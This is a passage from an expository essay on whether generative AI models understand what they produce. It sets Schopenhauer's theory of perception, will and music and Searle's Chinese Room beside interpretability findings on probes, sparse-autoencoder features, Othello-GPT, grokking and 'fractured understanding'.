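| What it does | Passes from an effect to its cause | Forms and combines concepts |
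| What it produces | Perceived objects | Judgements, plans and language |
| Who has it | All animals, including people | People only |
| How it goes wrong | Illusion, such as the stick in water | Error, such as a false doctrine |

For Schopenhauer, reason depends on understanding for its material. We form a concept by keeping something general from what we perceive and leaving out the rest, so he calls concepts "representations of representations". We can base one concept on another, but the series has to end in perception. He also credits understanding, not reason, with the great discoveries of science. He thinks Robert Hooke's insight into gravitation and Antoine Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen came when each suddenly grasped a cause from its effect, and that they needed reason only to put what they had understood into abstract form.

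### Words with no perception behind them

In 1820 Schopenhauer scheduled his Berlin lectures at the same time as those of G. W. F. Hegel, a far more famous philosopher, and few students came to Schopenhauer's. He spent much of his life insulting Hegel and Hegel's predecessors Fichte and Schelling. Xhignesse, in *Schopenhauer's Perceptive Invective*, shows that these insults, which readers tend to attribute to jealousy, also express his theory of concepts.

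The complaint is that these philosophers combined very abstract concepts, such as being and the infinite, without asking what perceptions lay behind them. Each step of abstraction removes some content. Xhignesse gives the example of a unicorn called Yuni. Moving from "Yuni" to "unicorn" removes whatever is peculiar to Yuni, and moving from "unicorn" to the variable *x* removes even the horn. You can handle *x* as easily as any symbol in algebra, but it no longer carries any information about unicorns.

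Xhignesse also uses Euler's formula, eⁱˣ = cos x + i sin x. Anyone who knows the rules can substitute π for x, look up that cos π is −1 and sin π is 0, and conclude that e^(iπ) = −1 without knowing what the formula describes. Mathematicians can at least say how to interpret their symbols, whereas Schopenhauer accuses Hegel and his followers of leaving the interpretation to the reader. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people get meaning from an LLM's text in the same way, by supplying the interpretation themselves.

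Schopenhauer compares the philosophical writing of his century to homeopathy, with a tiny amount of thought diluted in fifty pages of words. Elsewhere he says that people of limited ability rely on stock phrases they hardly understand, so that their speech is little more than "parrot chatter". About 170 years later, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues compared language models to parrots. Xhignesse takes no position on whether the charge against Hegel was fair.

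### The argument from perception

The charge suggests the following argument about generative models:

1. A concept has content only if its grounds lead back to perception.
2. Anyone who combines concepts without such content does not understand what they are saying.
3. A generative model combines concepts but perceives nothing.
4. Therefore, a generative model does not understand what it produces.

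Schopenhauer states the premise about content himself. The premise about understanding generalises his complaint about Hegel. It uses "understanding" in the everyday sense, because his term *Verstand* does not concern speech. The premise about models is an addition to his argument.

That addition is too generous by Schopenhauer's standards. Concepts are representations in his sense, so they exist only for a subject. If a model is not a subject, it has no concepts to combine, only the signs that people use for them. A critic of AI could then leave perception aside and argue that nothing is understood without a subject. This argument is shorter, but the critic has to assume that a model is not a subject. Schopenhauer cannot prove that, because he holds that nobody ever observes a subject. When he credits an elephant with understanding, he relies on what the elephant does. He could reply that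 elephants also have bodies much like ours, but he would then need to explain why that likeness matters more than likeness in behaviour.

Suppose a robot works out from a camera image that a cup is standing behind a box, and reaches around the box to get it. By Schopenhauer's definition, understanding is just passing from an effect to its cause, so the robot understands what is in front of it, as a dog does. A follower of Schopenhauer could object that this process has to start from sensation, and that an animal is aware of its sensations while the robot may be aware of nothing. That is a fair reading, since he describes sensation as an immediate awareness of changes in the body. But the dog would then differ from the robot in its awareness rather than its grasp of causes, and the argument would depend on the experience requirement.

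The argument is stronger against a model trained only on text. Such a model is the reverse of the elephant, because it has the products of reason without any perception for them to rest on. However, Schopenhauer allows for concepts of things one has never seen, such as a city known only from geography. That concept still leads back to perception, but the perceptions are those of travellers and mapmakers. A defender of LLMs can argue that whatever concepts they have lead back in the same way to the perceptions of the people who wrote the text.

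The geography student still differs from a text-only model, which has never seen a street or river, because the student has seen others and can use them to make sense of the book. The premise that concepts lead back to perception leaves open whether those perceptions can all be other people's. Philosophers who discuss borrowed reference disagree about a similar question.

Schopenhauer thought poorly of second-hand knowledge. Bather Woods, in *Schopenhauer's Inverted Turing Test*, quotes his remark that a truth we have merely learned "sticks to us like an artificial limb", whereas one we have reached by our own thinking is like a natural limb. The comparison makes learned truths inferior to truths we have worked out, but not empty, since people can walk on an artificial leg.

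### Arithmetic and the inverted Turing test

Schopenhauer called arithmetic the lowest of all mental activities, citing as proof that it was the only one a machine could perform. He added that calculating machines were already in frequent use in England. Bather Woods guesses that Schopenhauer was thinking of the inventions of the English mathematician Charles Babbage.

The remark fits Schopenhauer's general view of mathematics. He says we can learn from it only how many and how much, which is not what we most want to know about the things we perceive. He also thinks calculating requires only the lower mental faculties, and he accuses Hegel's school of reducing philosophy to a kind of calculation with words.

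Bather Woods reads the remark as an inverted Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that if an interrogator can't reliably tell a machine from a person, we have grounds to say the machine can think. Schopenhauer instead concluded that an activity can't be the height of human intelligence if a machine can do it.

This principle caused Schopenhauer no difficulty when arithmetic was the only example. Machines now hold conversations, draft legal arguments and write songs, so a consistent follower would have to rank these activities low too, even inventing melodies, which Schopenhauer considered the work of genius. The follower might answer that a song generator produces the same kind of result as a composer without doing what the composer does. But the same may be true of a calculating machine, and then we can't infer from its success that arithmetic is a low activity. Similarly, nobody would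 infer from the success of Block's imaginary table of stored conversations that human conversation is a lowly form of looking things up.

Bather Woods concludes from the remark that we don't know what the height of human intelligence is, but can be confident that we have it and machines don't, and that our task is to find it. This could be a useful prompt for studying human abilities. It is a weak argument about machines, because it assumes that nothing a machine does could count as the highest kind of intelligence.

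### The will, known from within

According to Schopenhauer, even perception and reason together show us only how things appear and which events follow which, not what things are in themselves. Physicists can state exactly how a stone falls, but they take gravity itself for granted. He compares earlier philosophers to someone who walks around a castle, looking in vain for an entrance and sketching the walls.

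Schopenhauer thinks that we could never know things from within if we were purely knowing subjects, like a cherub with a winged head and no body. But each of us has a body and knows it in two ways. We perceive it as an object, just as we perceive a table, and we also know it directly, as will. When you raise your arm, the act of will and the movement are a single event that you know both from within and from outside, so one does not cause the other. A plan for next week, by contrast, remains a thought until you act on it. Schopenhauer says that pain and pleasure also belong to the inner side and are not representations at all. In pain, something happens to the body against the will, and in pleasure, something happens in accord with it.

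He then extends this discovery to the rest of the world. He thinks that anyone who seriously believed that only their own body has an inner side, and that everything else is mere appearance, would need a cure, not a refutation. He therefore attributes will to other people, to animals and plants, and even to the forces that turn a magnet and pull a stone to the ground. "Will" is his name for the inner nature of everything, taken from the example we know best, so he doesn't mean that a stone has motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens will and representation to two sides of a coin, neither of which causes the other.

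### The argument from the will

A second argument about generative models starts from this doctrine:

1. Perception and concepts give us only the outside of things.
2. We know our own body from within, as will, and can grasp the inner side of other things only by analogy with it.
3. A generative model has no will that it knows from within.
4. Therefore, a generative model has at most the outside of things.

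The premises about perception and the body are Schopenhauer's, and the premise about models is again an addition.

Schopenhauer thinks machines have will too, so that addition can't be shortened to "machines have no will". He describes a machine that works through the weight and rigidity of its parts. If someone lays its copper plates on zinc with an acid between them, an electrical force acts, and if someone heats it in oxygen, it burns and chemical forces take over. For Schopenhauer, all these forces are will at a low level, so a computer has will as much as anything else does. The argument therefore needs a narrower notion, which we can call embodied willing. A being has this if it has a body and experiences that body's actions, needs and injuries from within.

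Schopenhauer might add that a computer has no will *of its own*. He thinks a living thing is more than an assembly of physical and chemical forces, because its life-force uses them as a smith uses a hammer and anvil. A computer would be only an assembly of such forces, built for its makers' purposes. But biologists have abandoned the idea of a life-force. Without it, he needs another way to distinguish an organism from a machine complex enough to maintain and protect itself.

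A robot body would not obviously give a model embodied willing. Sensors in the joints can measure where an arm is, but this represents the arm as one more object, which is the kind of knowledge Schopenhauer contrasts with willing. The rewards in reinforcement learning are not obviously pleasures either, since they could change a model's parameters without the model enjoying anything. These points do not prove that a robot could not have embodied willing. Anyone who believes that machines might have experiences will reject the premise about models, and Schopenhauer gives us no independent way to check it.

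Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the outside of things, in Schopenhauer's sense, includes everything that physics, chemistry and history can teach. Even the mechanic who understands a car's cooling system knows only its outside. A model that had access only to the outside of things could still understand engines as she does, and probably a good deal of contract law. But it would not grasp pain, fear or longing, or anything that we understand through them.

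### Music as a copy of the will

This lack should matter most in music. According to Schopenhauer, the other arts show us the will indirectly, through particular things. Architecture shows the conflict between weight and rigidity, and tragedy shows conflicts between people. Music depicts nothing in the visible world, yet he thinks it affects us more strongly than any other art because it copies the will itself.

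The likeness lies mainly in melody. A melody leaves its keynote, wanders through other notes and returns, much as people go from desire to satisfaction and then to a new desire. Quick melodies that don't stray far sound cheerful because satisfaction comes soon. Slow melodies sound sad when they run into painful dissonances and take several bars to return. A sustained keynote would soon become unbearable, like boredom. Schopenhauer extends the comparison to the whole of nature. The slow bass corresponds to inorganic matter, the middle voices to plants and animals, and the melody to a human life, in which each part connects with what came before. But music expresses grief itself, never one person's grief at one event.

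Schopenhauer admits that he can't prove that music is a copy of the will, because nobody can perceive the will and compare the two. Leibniz had called music unconscious counting. Schopenhauer agrees that its form follows numerical rules, but replies that if music were only that, a symphony would please us only as solving a sum does. His own theory accounts for the further pleasure that Leibniz's leaves out.

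On this account, people can make and enjoy music without either kind of understanding that Schopenhauer distinguishes from will. Listeners don't work back from the notes to their causes, as they do when they perceive an object. Concepts don't help the composer, who "speaks the deepest wisdom, in a language that his reason does not understand". Schopenhauer compares composers to people under hypnosis, who reveal things they know nothing of when awake. Schopenhauer thinks composers capture only the surface of the world when they deliberately imitate it, as Joseph Haydn does in *The Seasons*.

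Someone who accepts Schopenhauer's theory can't dismiss a music model for having no concept of what its music expresses, because according to the theory the greatest composers have no such concept either. They do know their own will directly, although they can't put it into concepts. Schopenhauer says that real music must come from this direct knowledge, which a model trained on recordings would seem to lack.

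It is less clear that the music would be worse. If a melody resembles the will through its form, meaning how far it strays from the keynote and how it returns, then any melody with the same form should resemble it equally well. A model could learn such forms from human songs and produce a new tune that expresses longing, although nothing in the model ever longed for anything. Schopenhauer would have to say either that the tune only seems to express longing or that the model has borrowed the expression from the people whose songs it learned from. Studies of how listeners respond to machine-made music can show whether they notice a difference, but not which description is correct.

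### Embodied experience without the metaphysics

We can think that having a body matters without accepting Schopenhauer's claim that gravity is a form of will. Two of his other claims are plausible without his metaphysics. One is that abstract thought depends on perception, a view he shared with empiricists such as John Locke. The other is that we understand pain, effort and desire at least partly by experiencing them.

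Durt, Froese and Fuchs defend a modern view close to these claims in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, drawing on Wittgenstein and on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. In one test, they gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked whether the respondent had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. The model generated an answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A participant could easily have written it, although the model had no experience of the pandemic.

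To explain how this is possible, Durt and colleagues begin with how people talk. We often start a sentence with only a vague idea of where it will go. The first words allow some continuations and rule out others, and more words occur to us without our searching for them, a skill we acquired by speaking. What people say leaves patterns in the language that guide what others say later. Durt and colleagues liken this to making a collage. An LLM picks up the statistical outlines of the patterns from written text and rearranges them. Readers then supply the missing context. On this account, the text makes sense because human experience shaped the patterns, so we can explain the model's success without crediting it with understanding or experience.

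Durt and colleagues claim only that there is a better explanation of what LLMs do, which is a more cautious position than either argument from Schopenhauer. They think that statistical patterns preserve part of the meaning that words have in use, so they do not call the model's words empty. They also do not argue that machines could never have what people have.

A defender of machine understanding can accept this explanation of where the patterns came from and still ask how a language model selects the right ones. Most questions are new in some respect, so it can't just copy an old answer. If it selects patterns using an internal model of the subject, then on a model-based account it understands the subject to some degree, whoever first made the patterns. Durt and colleagues themselves say that human speech relies on ready-made patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand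 what they say.

The strength of this reply depends on the subject. An account of how the pandemic spread could be accurate and well organised even if its author had not lived through it. The survey answer is different because it reports the speaker's own anxiety. GPT-3 may have captured very well how anxious people describe themselves, but if it had no feelings, the report was false. Someone who has never seen a desert can learn about thirst there from books, but they have at least been thirsty. Embodied experience seems to matter most when the subject is itself an experience, or when someone claims to have had one.

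### Schopenhauer and Searle

Searle argued that a program handles only the form of symbols, and that this is not enough for meaning. Schopenhauer criticized Hegel on similar grounds. Neither Searle nor Schopenhauer would accept fluent use of signs as proof of understanding, though they disagree about what else understanding requires.

Searle thinks programs lack the causal powers by which brains produce minds. Schopenhauer would find this circular, as he does materialism, because a brain is an object and an object already presupposes a subject. He thinks empty talk lacks perception, and that a purely knowing mind would lack a will known from within. Searle's theory therefore leads us to ask which physical systems have the right causal powers, while Schopenhauer's leads us to ask what a system perceives and whether anything matters to it.

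The man in the Chinese Room has nearly everything that Schopenhauer requires. He can see, he has a body and he presumably has desires. He lacks only a connection between the Chinese characters and things he has perceived. If someone showed him a hamburger whenever the character for it came up, he would start to learn Chinese. Searle could agree, but he would deny that this helps a computer, since a camera only gives the computer more symbols. Schopenhauer also thinks that the senses at first deliver only data, but he holds that the data become perception when the perceiver passes from effects to causes, which even the simplest animals can do. To convince him that a robot perceives, one would have to show that it really does this, and perhaps that it is aware of doing so. Searle would still object if the robot did this only by running a program.

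Searle's and Schopenhauer's arguments also differ in how well they apply to music. Searle's argument concerns symbols that stand for things, as the word "hamburger" does. A waltz doesn't stand for anything in that way, so it is hard to say what meaning a program that composes one is missing. Schopenhauer can answer that the program has never wanted anything, so it has no direct knowledge of the will, which he thinks melodies copy. Accepting this answer requires believing either his theory of the will or the more modest claim that only someone who has longed for something can understand the longing in a tune.

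## What has been found inside the models

Researchers can record every number an LLM calculates and change any of them to see what happens. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, lets them partly determine whether the LLM answers a question with shallow statistics or with an internal model of the subject.

In 2015, researchers who inspected neurons one at a time found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although nobody had programmed them to (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). By mid-2024, others could extract recognisable concepts from models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Much of the most detailed evidence comes from small networks built to study a single task, or from commercial models released in 2024.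 This evidence shows what networks of this type can learn, but a 2026 model may do the same task differently.

### Probes, features and circuits

When an LLM processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron. A probe is a small separate program that uses these numbers to predict whether the text has some property. To build one, researchers run labelled examples with and without the property through the model and adjust the probe until its predictions match the labels. They then test it on new examples.

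The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·x + b. It multiplies each activation in the list x by the matching weight in the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A positive total indicates the property is present. Suppose a probe for sarcasm uses three neurons, with weights of 1, −2 and 4 and a constant of −3. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3, which indicates sarcasm. If they are 1, 1 and 0, the total is 1 − 2 + 0 − 3 = −4, which indicates no sarcasm.

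Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, to detect whether a statement was true. When researchers gave the model plainly true and plainly false statements, the probe told them apart with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model was unable to work out the right one.

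A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. In a more open-ended study, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of what the neurons in GPT-2 respond to. The descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

Beckmann and Queloz give a likely explanation, known as superposition. A model seems to represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, usually involving many neurons. If these directions can overlap slightly, a layer has room for far more of them than it has neurons. The overlap causes some interference, because activating one concept slightly activates others. But concepts that seldom occur together, such as the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics, can share neurons with little interference.

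Researchers separate the concepts again with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations. Its middle layer has far more neurons than the layer it copies, but a training penalty keeps nearly all of them close to zero for any given input. Only a few neurons therefore represent each set of activations, and each of these often corresponds to one recognisable concept, or feature. Researchers identify the concept by looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most. The method can split one concept into several features or pick up statistical artefacts, so a plausible label doesn't prove that the model uses the concept.

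A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. A simple circuit called an induction head completes repeated sequences. When a text mentions Michael Jordan, one attention component marks "Jordan" as coming after "Michael". If "Michael" appears again, another component finds the token with this mark and makes "Jordan" a likely continuation. The same circuit works for random strings, so it is a general procedure rather than a stored fact about Michael Jordan. In circuit tracing, researchers graph which features activated which others as the model produced a particular answer. They have to label and group many of the features by hand, and the method works only for some prompts.

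### Why a correlation is not enough

Any system that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with what the text describes. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a climate model in which no variable stands for a jet stream. A trained classifier could still pick out jet streams from the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them.

A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. A list of moves determines the position on a game board, so a probe with access to the moves could in principle reconstruct the position even if the model never did. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. If that probe does equally well, the original probe's success is not evidence of what the model learned.

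Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, distinguishes between showing that information is present in a model and showing that the model uses it. Probes mainly show that information is present, while interventions, such as switching a feature off or forcing it to a high value, can show that the model uses it. The truth probe alone doesn't show whether Llama-3-8B's answers depend on the information the probe detects.

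Interventions also partly answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that anyone can interpret a model's vectors in infinitely many ways. Most of those interpretations wouldn't help anyone predict the effect of changing a vector. But the objection still applies when two subjects have exactly the same structure, because an intervention would have the same effect whichever subject the vectors were about.

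### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it learns facts that connect different things, and principled understanding if it connects many facts through a rule. The same model can reach different tiers on different tasks.

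Their main example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Using a sparse autoencoder, researchers found a feature that became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and even in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Pictures of the bridge activated it too. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also have responded to these inputs, so the researchers checked what else activated this one. Similar bridges and other San Francisco sights sometimes activated it weakly, but it responded most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present.

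The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model's answer was that it was an AI and had none. The altered model's answer was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", with a description of its orange colour and its towers. Its answers on other subjects also returned to the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can control what the model produces. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes to a normal answer, because ten times the maximum is far outside the model's ordinary operation.

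The same study found millions of other features, including one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. In other work, a feature for eyes responded to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye. These inputs have little in common as strings of characters, so counts of which strings occur together would not explain the response. A sceptic can reply that grouping things correctly is only a small part of having a concept. Someone who has the concept of a cat also knows that cats are mammals and have fur, and a model would need similar links between its features.

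### States of the world: Texas and Othello

Beckmann and Queloz locate many such links in the small networks that follow attention in each layer. In a simplified picture, when a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the parameters of these networks activate further features, such as "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". The model thus adds to the information in the text.

Some questions require two such steps. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The traced graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although "Texas" did not appear in the question. This is different from a stored association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". The graph is a hypothesis about what caused the answer, which researchers can test by replacing the features for Texas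 with those for California. If the graph is right, the answer should change to Sacramento.

These links stay fixed after training, but many situations change while someone is describing them. To test whether a model could track such changes, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't directly show what is on the board, because a disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

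Othello-GPT received only lists of moves from Othello games, without a board or the rules, and was trained to predict the next move. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that followed an opening the researchers had removed from the training data. About a quarter of all possible games start with that opening, so memory of past games can't explain the result.

In this study, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same method failed on a network with random parameters. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The network had represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

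Both teams then altered the activations so that the network represented a different board, for example one with a black disc turned white. The network now produced moves that were legal on the altered board, including moves that were illegal on the original. This worked even for positions that can't arise in a real game. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to people call out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on its perch arranged like the discs on the board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out moves that fit the new arrangement.

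This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal model of the board. It is much weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because Othello, unlike most of what people write about, has few rules, 64 squares and no hidden information. The network also relied less on its board representation near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler methods were enough by then.

### Principles: how a network learned to add

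The highest of the three tiers requires a general rule. The clearest example is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later in training suddenly begins to get the new ones right. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where it means a deep, alien kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz report that a researcher discovered the effect after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

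Nanda and colleagues trained a small, single-layer network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 14, which wraps around to 2. The network's clock had 113 numbers. The network received examples but no rule. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its score on those sums rose to nearly 100%.

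The researchers found that the network was adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° corresponds to 2. The wrapping is automatic because 420° and 60° have the same sine and cosine. The network finds the cosine of the sum with the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar formula gives the sine.

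The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer gets 1, the highest possible score, but its neighbours get 0.87, and a difference this small could easily lead to errors. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. The table shows how this would work on a 12-hour clock with two circles, where each step is 30° on the first and 150° on the second.

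| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer is now a full point ahead of any other. The real network used five circles.

The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised examples, then gradually built the general circuit alongside them, and finally lost what it had memorised. Its score on new sums jumped only in this last phase. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, caused the shift because it favours a single rule over thousands of separately stored answers that the rule can produce.

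Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network, training it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and saw the same delayed jump. He regards this as an especially clear case of a system coming to understand something, because the network's internal structure matches the structure of the rule. He notes that without weight decay the network would have gone on memorising indefinitely, and that nothing suggests it grasped arithmetic beyond this one task. The network understands modular addition on both an ability-based account, because it can do every sum, and a model-based account, because of how it gets the answers.

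### Shortcuts beside general mechanisms

Large models, which learn from text on many subjects, rarely work so neatly. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at about 92, while others worked out how it ended, including one that found the last digit, 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Freeborn cites another study of arithmetic in LLMs, which found that they used a "bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that hold only for some ranges of numbers, rather than memorised sums or the general method taught at school.

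People do something similar. Someone adding in their head may also estimate the total and check the last digit separately, and we would not conclude that they don't understand addition. But the model's heuristics may not cover every case, while a person who notices that a trick has failed can go back to the method it came from.

A shortcut can also override a general mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one example, the premises are that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, and the conclusion is that all apples are fruits. In another, the premises are that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, and the conclusion is that some apples are institutions. Both arguments are valid, although the second has absurd premises. The researchers found a circuit in the model that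 handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were and often overrode it, so the model was less likely to accept the second argument.

Researchers have partly separated the mechanisms models use for recall from those they use for reasoning. They identified which parameters matter for many different inputs and which matter for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model lost much of its ability to recite texts word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. It largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt.

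Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" and compare an LLM to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They therefore find a good track record less reassuring in an LLM than in a person. A correct answer might come from a general mechanism, from a shortcut that happened to work, or from both.

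### Good predictions without the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether accurate prediction leads to a grasp of the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton explained them by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network had also learned Newton's law.

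The researchers gave the network a small number of examples of the force on a planet at each point of its orbit and trained it to predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if the network had already represented orbits in Newton's terms, but it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each set of solar systems.

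Their general method is to test what a model infers from very little data. For Othello, one can give every board position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games and look at its predictions for the others. Two different sequences of moves may lead to the same position, and a model that bases its predictions on positions should give both sequences the same label. One measure is how often the predictions agree for sequences that reach the same position, and another is how often they differ for sequences that reach different positions. Both are necessary, because a model that answered 1 every time would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

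The Othello models did poorly on Vafa and colleagues' test. They tended to treat positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both, even when the discs were in different places. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a network may work out the whole board to find the legal moves and still rely only on the legal moves when it learns something new. But it suggests that a model that has a representation for one purpose can't necessarily use it for another. The researchers also found that models with better scores on the test did better at learning new tasks that depended on the state of the board.

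The orbit experiment sets a high standard. Kepler would have failed it, since he knew nothing of Newton's force, yet he clearly understood more about the planets than someone who had only a table of their positions. The network's implied laws also changed from one set of data to another, which counts more heavily against it because a limited but genuine theory would have stayed the same.

Freeborn's own experiment with Mars suggests one reason for such failures. He trained one network on Tycho Brahe's observations to predict the planet's place in the sky directly from the date. It fitted curves to the data and captured real regularities, but contained nothing that corresponded to an orbit. In a second version, he built in the assumption that planets move around the Sun in ellipses and left the network to find the details. It arrived at an orbit of 687.05 days, against the modern figure of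 about 687, and an eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, against 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the assumptions he supplied account for much of this result, and leaves open whether a more powerful network could do without them.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes a definition of understanding that doesn't depend on human psychology, to explain why the same systems can look both impressive and shallow. Under this definition, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it. The model's terms must have stable connections to the target, and the system must be able to use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, from pure memorising to a compact model that works in a wide range of conditions.

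He argues that neural networks often understand things by this definition. But they usually fall short of what he calls the ideal of scientific understanding, in which a theory uses symbols that people can inspect and discuss, derives what we observe from something more basic, and covers many cases with a few principles. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that networks fall short in five characteristic ways.

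| Characteristic | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic misalignment | The network's variables differ from the ones people would naturally use | "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT |
| Non-reducibility | Many local rules take the place of a few general principles | Heuristics for arithmetic |
| Local fracturing | A harmless change in the input can lead to very different behaviour | A network that copied even numbers correctly but not odd ones |
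| Proxy dependence | The network relies on cues that hold only in its training data | An image classifier that goes by the background |
| Representational fragmentation | The network mixes separate factors together across many neurons | Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts |

Freeborn also explains why this should be common. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and most of them are patchworks. Training improves the network in small steps, so it is likely to reach a patchwork before a unified solution. Once the errors are small, there is little pressure to change the network further, unless something like weight decay favors simplicity. The problem must also have a simple solution, which modular addition does but much of what people talk about may not.

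The hypothesis accounts for both the successes and the failures, but it is hard to refute because almost any mixture of the two would fit it. Its more specific claims are easier to test. If Freeborn is right, stronger pressure towards simplicity should make networks more unified and therefore better at handling unfamiliar cases. He bases his argument on small, well-defined problems and says that LLMs need separate treatment. One would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

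He also argues that human understanding can be fractured. Someone who catches a ball has an internal model of how balls move, but can't state it and would probably miss on the Moon. Most human understanding may be like this. If so, a network can fall short of the scientific ideal and that is no reason to deny that it understands.

### Whether a world model is enough

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even if a network contained an accurate, unified model of its subject, this might not amount to human understanding. They take a world model to be an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They claim only that understanding does not consist of having such a model, not that AI systems can't understand.

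One of their examples is a computer made of dominoes, invented by Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino stands up again shortly after it falls, so signals can travel around the network repeatedly. Someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes as the input, and the network tests whether any smaller number except 1 divides 641. If one does, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. With 641, that stretch never falls. A world model of the dominoes could trace the reason back step by step, since each domino stayed up because its neighbours did. But the overall explanation is that 641 is prime, and no record of which dominoes are standing contains that fact.

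Proofs are another example. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many prime numbers by assuming that a finite list is complete, multiplying all its members together and adding 1. If the list were 2, 3 and 5, the result would be 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. Euclid added 1 to produce those remainders, but a system could check that every step follows from the one before without knowing why he did. Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't feel they have understood a proof until they see why its steps come in that order.

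The last example is Niels Bohr's theory that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around the nucleus of an atom. Someone can picture these orbits clearly without knowing that the theory was meant to explain why atoms give off light only at particular frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper in holding that understanding a theory requires knowing what problem it was meant to solve.

A defender of world models can answer that "641 is prime" could be one of the states a model represents. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can include anything, the theory can never fail, because understanding itself would count as another state. That objection would be fair if people could add such states whenever they needed them, but researchers can test for an abstract state. They can look for a feature that responds to prime numbers in many settings, switch it off and see whether the model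 can still explain why the dominoes never fell.

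## Tests of whether models can use what they can state

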